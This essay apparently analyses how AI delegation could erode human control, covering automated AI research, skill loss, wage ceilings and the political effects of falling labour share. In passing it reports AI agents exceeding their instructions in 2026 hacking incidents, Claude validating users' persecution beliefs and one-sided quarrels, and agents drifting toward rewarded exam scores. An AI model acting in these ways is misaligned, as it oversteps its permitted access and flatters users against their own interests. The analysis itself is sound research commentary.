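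Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement, much as the director depends on her assistant's. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

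The people responsible for noticing the change may also notice it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds ever better AI) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who reads the METR report as a sign that Anthropic has crossed a further threshold, for "dramatic acceleration".

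### Whose goals an AI pursues

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the assistant matters because he prefers some projects to others. It is less obvious what it would mean for an AI to prefer a project, because people use "goal" to mean several things.

When a company asks an AI research agent to make a medical chatbot more accurate, the company chooses accuracy as the final goal, the one to achieve for its own sake. The agent then breaks the job into subgoals, which matter only as steps towards accuracy, such as getting more patient records, obtaining more computing time or avoiding a slow approval process. The company may never have considered these steps and might object to some of them. The agent's training can also imply goals, whether or not anyone wrote them down, because its developer rewarded some results and not others. If the reward came from scores on medical exams, for example, the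 agent may favour experiments that raise exam scores even where these do little for patients.

*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) takes the opposing view, that AI systems form no goals of their own. There are good reasons for this view. People choose the data, the reward and the instructions, and a model has no hunger or career to motivate it. Talk of what an AI "wants" can also make a company's decision look like a natural event, so that nobody asks who chose the reward.

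The view is most convincing about final goals, since there is no evidence in Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures that an AI has picked an ultimate purpose with no human origin. It is much less convincing about subgoals, because an agent that turns a high-level prompt into a plan must choose steps that nobody specified. AI agents have also exceeded their instructions, most visibly in the 2026 hacking incidents that The Indian Express mentions. A defender could reply that a subgoal still serves a human purpose and so isn't the system's own, but that distinction would matter little to someone whose computer an agent broke into.

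An AI can have real authority without having desires. A driver who tells a satnav where she is going keeps control of her destination. If she asks it to suggest somewhere for dinner and always accepts, it affects which restaurants survive, even though it has no preferences about food. Similarly, the medical company's research would drift towards exam scores if its directors approved most of the agent's proposals, and these approvals would gradually produce the reverse adaptation Winner describes.

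If an AI's goals all come from people, there is a serious possibility that real authority is passing to the company that trains it and not to the AI. When thousands of organisations take advice from the same model, its developer's training choices influence all of them, though no board or electorate voted for this influence. How much authority the developer gains depends on whether it can predict what its training will produce. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI that remains true to human intentions, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. To the extent that a developer can't foresee what its model will tend to advise, the advice can lead users to outcomes that neither they nor the developer chose.

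### Why companies delegate

A company that used only the AI proposals it could check would often lose to one that also used unchecked proposals. Suppose that an AI makes 100 proposals a day, of which 95 are good, and that a careful person can review 10. Each good proposal earns the company one unit of profit and each bad one costs it five. A company that uses only reviewed proposals, and catches every mistake, earns an average of 9.5 units a day. A rival that accepts all 100 earns 95 and loses 25, for a profit of 70. The first company would earn more only if a bad proposal cost more than about 17 times what a good one earns.

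These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the decision depends on the harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. If a mistake would bring down an aircraft, the company has a strong reason to keep checking. If the harm falls on other people, as when a product slowly damages its users, the company can ignore it and delegate more than society would want. Companies can also review only the riskiest proposals, but then someone has to identify them, and with 30,000 agents at work, another AI would probably do that.

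Competition puts a company that holds back alone at a disadvantage. Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single laboratory would mostly change which company leads. The same pressure exists inside companies, where researchers want to keep their experiments going. In August OpenAI required its Astra model to run under stricter security, and within a week the computing power that went to models of that class fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, and the increased use of those models made up for about 85% of the drop.

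Anthropic thinks it is possible to keep delegating without losing control. In one of the company's three scenarios for the future, reported by The Decoder, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would direct work that once took 100 to 1,000 people. If she spent an eight-hour day only checking that work, she would have just under five minutes for each person's daily output, or about half a minute at the upper end. By the same calculation, a researcher at OpenAI in August had over two and a half hours for each agent's day of work. A manager with five minutes can still set a general direction and reject anything that looks absurd, as the head of a large company does now. But the head of a large company relies on layers of people who understand the details and can warn her, and in Anthropic's scenario most of those layers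 would be AI.

### Losing the skill to take back control

Delegation would worry people less if they could easily reverse it. The director could go back to studying proposals herself as soon as the AI's advice got worse, but only if she still knew how.

*The enrichment paradox* cites the best-known measurement of this problem, a study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom these experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

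The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Not every lost skill matters, either. Few people regret being unable to work out a square root by hand, because calculators are reliable and easy to check. But an endoscopist needs her skill when the AI is unavailable or wrong, since she will not catch an adenoma it missed if she no longer looks as carefully. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, disuse makes it harder for the superior to become informed. E falls at first because studying the question no longer seems worth her time, then falls further because she has become worse at it.

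Research could lose skills more slowly, as newcomers fail to acquire them. Anthropic says its employees start by carrying out other people's solutions, then learn to design their own, and later learn to choose problems. AI is taking over that work in the same order. A laboratory could keep its senior researchers in charge of priorities for years while training hardly anyone to replace them. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams set up for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them because agents can now help. This saves time, but a newcomer who asks an agent may hear less about why an experienced colleague would not run the experiment at all. No measurement of this effect yet matches the Polish study.

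People also hand over choices in their own lives, without pressure from an employer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used an automated method that protects users' privacy to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in between one in 70 and one in 50.

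In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or called a partner manipulative after hearing only the user's side of a quarrel. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send word for word. Some of these users later regretted it and wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. Claude had no authority over these relationships, and the users could have ignored or rewritten anything it wrote.

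The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom shows what the person did next. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Claude, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. Most worryingly, users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so their satisfaction at the time is a poor guide to whether they have kept control. A developer that trained its models to earn such ratings would be rewarding the models for taking over people's choices.

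## How human work could lose its economic value

A director who approves whatever her AI proposes can draw a salary only while her company can't get the same work from the AI for less. The cost of using AI instead could eventually limit the pay of everyone who works for a living. Whether AI lowers wages therefore depends on how much human work it can do and how much it costs to run.

### Why earlier machines raised wages

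Suppose a labourer takes nine hours to dig a trench and one hour to fit a pipe in it. His employer then buys an excavator that digs the trench in minutes. The labourer now spends nearly all his time fitting pipes, and lays almost ten in the time one used to take. The excavator does nine-tenths of his old job, but it has made the remaining tenth far more valuable. Some of the gain goes to the excavator's owner and some to customers, who pay less for each pipe. But as long as only people can fit pipes, firms that want to lay more of them have to compete for workers, which pushes wages up.

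Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Making anything takes physical action, which he calls hardware, and instructions for that action, which he calls software. His model is:

Output = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

L is human physical labour, K is machines, H is human mental work and Ψ is computer programs, including AI. The plus signs mean that a machine can replace muscle and a program can replace thought. But hardware (L and K) and software (H and Ψ) can't replace each other, so income tends to go to whichever is scarcer. Engines and tractors made physical power plentiful, which left mental work scarce and raised the demand for skilled people.

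AI adds to the supply of mental work. In Growiec's model, if machines can't do some essential part of that work, people remain the bottleneck and continue to earn a good living. If machines can do all of it, computing power becomes the scarce resource, and he expects the labour share, the part of national income that goes to human work, to fall towards zero. The labourer would be in this position once a robot could both dig and fit pipes, because he would have no task left for the machines to make more valuable.

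### The wage ceiling

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people could earn if some finite amount of computing could do any job that people do, including physical jobs, and the world's computing power kept growing without limit. Under those assumptions, employers would pay nobody more than the cost of the computing that does the same work. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

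Suppose an AI needs 2 chip-hours (one chip running for two hours, or two chips for one) to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and a chip-hour costs $3. The bookkeeper can then earn at most $6 an hour. If better software halves the computing needed every year, this maximum falls to $3 after one year and to about $0.38 after four, even though the bookkeeper is still just as good at the job.

The yearly halving is only an illustration. In Restrepo's model, the computing needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, and a chip-hour keeps some value because it always has other uses. Wages therefore settle above zero. A chip shortage could also raise the ceiling. If the price of a chip-hour rose to $30, the bookkeeper's first ceiling would be $60 instead of $6.

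Even a stable wage can become a negligible part of the economy. When every kind of work is essential to growth, Restrepo's long-run formula is:

Output = A × (Q + C)

Q is the economy's computing power, C is the amount of computing that would replace all its workers, and A is what a unit of computing produces. Because Q and C are added together, more chips no longer make a worker more productive the way the excavator did. If Q and C are equal, workers receive half of all income. If Q then grows to 99 times C, they receive 1%, even though nobody's wage has changed. Restrepo takes his title from this result. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but they "would not be missed" in his AGI world.

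### How wages could rise before they fall

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up, while *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) focuses on how it gets there. The paper divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all of the tasks, and machines take over the ones that need the least computing first. The tasks also depend on one another, as digging and pipe fitting do.

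Write K for the amount of machinery, L for the amount of labour and Φ for the share of tasks that machines can do. People earn more than the machines as long as:

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

As Φ rises, the same machines cover more tasks, while the same people crowd into fewer. Once the two sides of the formula are equal, labour is no longer scarce and a person earns only what a machine would. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to one of the cases they plot, with ten times as much machinery as labour and tasks that can barely substitute for one another. Wages are shown relative to the wage without automation, which is set to 1.

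| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages climb to almost seven times their original level and then fall by about 85%. Throughout the fall, roughly a tenth of all tasks still require people. So people can remain indispensable as a group and still see their pay collapse, because too many of them are competing for the remaining work.

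More machinery can postpone the fall, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks are always too complex for them. Wages and output both grow by about 2% a year.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
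- Machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- AI rapidly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machinery to make labour scarce again.

Whether human work loses its economic value depends mainly on whether it has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh give one reason to think it does: the brain has finite computing power. But they also note that society could decide to keep some tasks for people. In one extension of their model, production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually fall even if some tasks are always left for people. In another, AI also speeds up research, which can make everyone's work more productive and allow wages to grow again after a collapse.

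### An economy that triples while wages halve

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers can lose most of their income, but Restrepo proves that in his, total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, and that they would move there if it made them better off.

The two results are compatible because Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power, and human skill is its only scarce resource. People who moved to his zone would already have everything they needed. Real workers also need lorries, offices and land, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are limited, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model also never fall below the first row of the table, but they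 can fall to that level from six times as much.

An invented economy shows what a loss of this kind could look like:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income of the owners of capital | 40 | 270 |

Suppose a country's output triples from 100 to 300 while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages would fall by half, from 60 to 30. A smaller share doesn't always mean lower wages, because if it had fallen only to 20%, total wages would have stayed at 60. People who owned enough of the machines would also come out ahead, even if they lost their jobs. But anyone who lived on wages alone would be worse off, and a government that taxed only wages would lose half its tax base. The country could easily afford to compensate people who depend on wages, but growth alone would not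 make anyone do so.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that machines could make human work worthless, because people can be worth employing even when machines do the work better. People only need a comparative advantage in a task, which means that they give up less than a machine would by spending time on it.

Suppose an AI can check 20 contracts or write 4 letters per chip-hour, while a person can check one contract or write one letter per hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up checking 5 contracts for each letter it writes, whereas the person gives up only one. If the economy needs both, the person should write letters and leave the AI to check contracts.

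So the person has a job, but it pays very little. The AI could write the same letter in a quarter of a chip-hour, which costs $0.75 if a chip-hour costs $3. Nobody would pay the person more than $0.75 for an hour's work. Comparative advantage explains why both sides can gain from a trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to live on.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of the argument in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. Trade between people and an AGI could still be worthwhile because the AGI would always have something else to do with its time. Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal treatment of this idea, and wages in his model do stay above zero for that reason.

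Restrepo also explains why people could not keep all the letter writing for themselves. If only people wrote letters, more computing power would let the economy check more contracts but not produce more letters. If growth required more of both, firms would eventually use chips to write letters too, and the cost of the chips would then set the price of a letter. Similarly, when a small country trades with a very large one that makes both goods, the large country's costs can set the prices.

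Horses are the standard example of comparative advantage failing to protect a worker. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s but about 3 million by 1960. Horses were as strong as before, and there must still have been jobs in which their disadvantage against tractors was smallest. But the value of those jobs no longer covered the cost of feed and stabling, so farmers stopped breeding them. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that human workers could lose their economic value in the same way.

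Unlike horses, people can own the machines, vote for a share of what the machines produce, and choose to buy from one another. Ownership and votes would protect their income without raising the market value of their work. Only buying from one another gives people a reason to expect good wages.

### Work that machines can't do

All these models give a bleak result only if machines can eventually do nearly everything. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. He calls other work supplementary, and his examples include hospitality, the arts and possibly academic economics. He expects machines to take over all bottleneck work because its value would eventually rise enough to justify any finite amount of computing needed to do it. People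 could keep some supplementary work, but their pay would stay below the ceiling, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes how soon this would happen. Seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but can take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics takes relatively little. People could therefore keep doing essential physical work for a long time, which would keep labour's share of income above zero. This could be permanent if computing power stopped growing or if no amount of it were enough to do the work. Otherwise, the outcome Restrepo describes would mostly just be delayed, though a delay of several decades would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

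*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking what machines have done. On this view, people would still be needed to decide what to aim for, verify results and accept liability when something goes wrong. Verification looks like the least secure of these roles, since Anthropic already uses automated systems to select the tiny fraction of its agents' activity that a person sees. Liability seems safer, because a court can insist on a human defendant no matter how good the machines are. But one person can accept liability for the work of thousands of agents, so this role may not create many jobs.

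A bottleneck also helps only the people who can do the work that is scarce. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top can earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead. The excavator raised wages widely because many labourers could learn to fit pipes. If the last human task were designing new physics experiments, most people would gain nothing because they couldn't do it.

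### Work that people want from people

Some customers care who does the work as well as how well it is done. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might keep for people even when machines could do it, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. They also warn that these jobs could be threatened if AI judges proved so much fairer than human ones that it became hard to justify letting humans decide people's fates, or if robot priests became so convincing that congregations could not tell them from human ones.

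Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" would keep its value given enough computing power. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it.

These examples are persuasive for medicine, where the patient wants to get well. They are much weaker for a wedding singer or a football match, where customers may be paying partly for a human performer. Computing can't supply one, so the wage ceiling doesn't apply, which is why human chess has survived.

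Pay for this work would depend on what people with money want to buy. In the invented economy, the owners of capital receive 270. If they moved a ninth of that, or 30, from machine-made goods to services they wanted people to perform, and all of it went to the workers, total wages would return to 60. That is plausible, since rich people already spend heavily on restaurants, live entertainment and private tutors. But the labour share would still be only 20%, and most workers would depend on the tastes of a fairly small group of owners.

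### The labour market in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early effects of AI in payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

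Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as their peers' employment in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work.

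Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it is premature to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring, because the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home. Their study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners in particular, because they need more supervision than experienced staff and learn a lot by watching colleagues (The Irish Times, *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame*, 2026). The Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026).

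Deming's point about timing is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have made it worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening until the middle of 2026. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated where AI replaces tasks. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys, and they describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. Both explanations may be partly right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks, which would have made them easier to hand to AI.

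Other data on recent graduates point to causes besides AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that graduates' employment advantage began to shrink in the 2010s. In September 2023, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so it can hardly explain much of the decline up to then. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI.

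Adoption figures provide little evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. The Census Bureau surveys firms, so a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated a whole department. Surveys of workers find much higher rates of use, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates approaching 50% of the American workforce. If firms are slow to reorganise around AI, as those who regard it as a "normal technology" expect, its effect on jobs could come long after most people have started using it.

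None of these data test the wage ceiling directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change has been in employment rather than base pay. The ceiling would limit a worker's pay only once AI could do that person's job and any other job they could move to, and no dataset yet covers such an economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are highest shortly before they collapse, so high wages don't prove that workers are safe. A clearer warning would be a sustained fall in experienced workers' pay as computing became cheaper and output grew faster.

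## What happens to government when it no longer depends on its citizens

If wages fell while the economy grew, governments would have to get most of their money from somewhere else. Take the invented economy in which output triples from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, and suppose that the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%:

| | Before automation | After automation |
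|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 40.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 49.5 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |

Revenue more than doubles, so the government could afford to treat its citizens better than before, but it would gain less from doing so. Before automation, if better schools raised all wages by 10%, the treasury would collect an extra 1.8, three times what it would get from a 10% rise in capital income. After automation, the same rise in wages would bring in only 0.9, while a 10% rise in capital income would bring in about 4. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would therefore build power stations for data centres instead of schools.

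A general strike would also become a weaker threat. Before automation, it would cost the government the 18 it collects from wages and probably most of the rest of its revenue, because the machines would stop too. Afterwards, it might cost only 9 out of 49.5, provided the machines could run without the strikers.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, the state and culture. They make six claims:

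1. Large social systems, such as markets and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
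4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one may lose influence over the others.
6. People could end up disempowered, which means unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the implicit influence in the second claim. Customers can take their money elsewhere, so a café sells coffee they like. But they have that money mainly because somebody needs their work. If they lost their jobs, they could still prefer one café to another, but fewer businesses would care which. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this kind of influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

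All of this could happen without an AI rebelling. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, gave the example of clickbait on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know it is poor, but it gets more views than anything better. If every maker had a perfectly obedient AI, they would probably make more clickbait.

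History supports only part of the second claim. Lords depended on serfs for centuries, and plantation owners on slaves, without giving them a say in how they were ruled. People seem to gain influence from being useful only if they can also refuse to work, move away or fight back. Their usefulness may still limit how badly rulers treat them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says, noting that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. But this is a loose limit, since the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of around a fifth of Cambodia's population.

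### Soldiers, officials and a public that complies

Besides taxes, a government needs soldiers and police, officials to carry out its decisions, and a public that mostly obeys without being forced to. AI could reduce its need for all of them.

Military competition may help explain why states began educating ordinary people. On 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud recounts political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that Prussia began educating its citizens in the 1700s because armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants. The elite disliked the change but had to compete with other states. Duvenaud suggests that the process could reverse if robots became more effective than citizen soldiers.

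Soldiers can also refuse orders. Today, someone who announces a coup on the radio has to persuade many commanders and troops to go along with it, and a doubtful listener can call a soldier she knows to check whether the troops have joined. If the army were automated, the plotters might need only the administrator's password to control it.

Officials can refuse in small ways. A caseworker can overlook a missed deadline because the claimant was in hospital, and a police officer can let a protester go home. Governments have good reasons to give these jobs to AI, which could work all night, apply the rules consistently and take no bribes. But an AI that its superiors fully controlled would never refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

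People have the most leverage over government when they withdraw their cooperation. In 2022 Canadian lorry drivers who objected to a vaccine requirement for crossing the American border drove to the capital and honked their horns for weeks, a protest that people without lorries could not have staged. Duvenaud also believes that Canada ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because the economy needed people back at work. He adds that when the risk of forest fires was high in 2025, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods but let industry carry on there. These decisions are weak evidence because the governments had other reasons for them, but they suggest that economic need protects some everyday freedoms.

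Surveillance could make citizens' cooperation less important. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases helped to quell it. Those governments still needed the people they were watching, and a government that didn't would have less reason to hold back in suppressing unrest.

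### How one loss leads to another

If people lost influence over the economy, the state could try to protect them by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only moves the problem from the economy to politics, because the payments would be safe only as long as people kept control of the state.

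The companies that paid most of the tax would have influence of their own. Carvalho expects a government short of income tax revenue would have to make a deal with the AI industry, which would gain a say in what the government funds. Companies can also avoid tax by reporting their profits in tax havens. If the government in the invented economy could tax only a third of capital income, it would collect 22.5 in total, less than before automation, even though output had tripled.

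Culture, including beliefs and habits as well as art, affects both the economy and the state. Harmful ideas have always spread, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that communities with the most ruinous ideas tended to fail, and those ideas died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange ideas could keep such ideas in circulation even if they ruined every person who held them.

Affection for AI could influence politics much sooner. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in 2025, but backed down because so many users had formed intense relationships with the older model. Duvenaud concedes that this wasn't disempowerment, since people got what they asked for. But the episode makes it easier to imagine voters wanting AI systems to have money or legal rights, which the systems could then use to compete with people.

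The connections between economy, culture and state can also help people, as when voters get their government to break up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can work against the public. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. This example shows that checks and balances can fail, but not that they usually would.

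Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if they stay comfortable, or even get richer, but control a shrinking part of the economy and of political decisions. They are absolutely disempowered if they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. In the invented economy, the government could bring workers' income back to its old level by taxing the owners of capital, but half of that income would then depend on a policy that the next government could reverse.

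Relative disempowerment could become absolute without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a family owns land worth $100,000 and pays 1% property tax, or $1,000 a year. If data-centre companies bid up the price of land a hundredfold, the family will owe $100,000 a year. It can sell the land for $10 million, but a similar plot elsewhere may cost just as much. A family that rents would have to leave sooner and would have nothing to sell. Duvenaud notes that people already defend property taxes because they encourage older owners to leave houses that are too big for them. A legislature could exempt family homes, but only if families still had enough influence to get the exemption passed.

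### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get their money mainly from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these "rentier states". *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put other governments in the same position. A state that earns its money from AI gets little return from educating people, so it may stop investing in them.

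The Intelligence Curse proposes watching for this by checking whether rich countries' budgets start to look like those of resource states. Oil provides about 75% of the Saudi state's revenue and about 30% of Norway's. By comparison, in 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, and most OECD countries are rich democracies. In the invented economy, capital provides 82% of revenue after automation, but that includes income from shops and farms, so the government would not necessarily depend on a single industry.

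Rulers with similar resources can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute generous welfare in countries like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. If they are right, Omanis did well partly because they could threaten their ruler, and automated police could take that power away.

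Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. He found at least some support for three explanations: governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy loyalty, they can pay for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

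Countries with oil may have been less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to rule this out in 2011 by tracking changes within each country, with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil wealth reduced democracy. Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014) and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s. But governments in developing countries then took control of oil money that had gone to foreign companies, and since about 1980 oil has been a clear obstacle to democratic transitions. According to *The big oil change*, Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they assumed the relationship had stayed the same for 200 years. Lall reached a similar conclusion using a different method for handling missing data.

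This later work fits the comparison with AI fairly well, since oil seems to have made a difference once governments themselves received the money. But the research mostly concerns countries that were not yet democratic. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, which doesn't mean that it turns democracies into dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. So the evidence from oil should worry people who live under autocrats more than people in established democracies.

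Norway is the most encouraging case. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and an active press, before it discovered oil. It has since saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but one reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The Norwegian state also still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its example can't show how a democracy would behave if it no longer needed its people to work.

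Drago and Laine expect AI to have stronger effects than oil. Oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to prepare its people for other work, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks. AI could replace both, and it keeps improving. But AI also differs from oil in ways that make a government weaker. Unlike an oilfield, an AI company can move its profits and perhaps its data centres abroad. Oil states sell to foreigners who earn wages, but AI companies would have to find other customers if wages collapsed everywhere. Citizens can also use AI, including against their government.

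### Elections and courts that carry on

Citizens could lose control of their government even if elections continue. Suppose a party wins office by promising fairer housing benefits. The minister asks an AI for options and picks one. The AI drafts a bill, and members of parliament vote on it after reading summaries from their own AI assistants. Another system turns the act into thousands of detailed rules and decides each family's claim. If a family appeals, it uses AI to write its case, and the judge uses AI to find precedents and draft the judgment. People keep formal authority throughout this process but may have little real authority.

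Each of these changes could be an improvement. Families would get answers in minutes, and those who couldn't afford a lawyer would have something close to one. Duvenaud expects politicians who rely on AI to represent voters better in the short run. But fewer people would be able to spot mistakes. If the system wrongly refused families who moved house often, no caseworker would notice the pattern, and the minister might have to rely on an AI to check whether the system had made an error. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI wrote and interpreted most laws, the laws could become too complicated for people to understand without its help.

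Voters might notice and demand that humans make the decisions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicts that politicians would promise this but not deliver it, because their countries couldn't risk falling behind. He says that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Switzerland did hold one in 1962, when voters rejected a ban, but the countries that built nuclear weapons did so without asking their voters.

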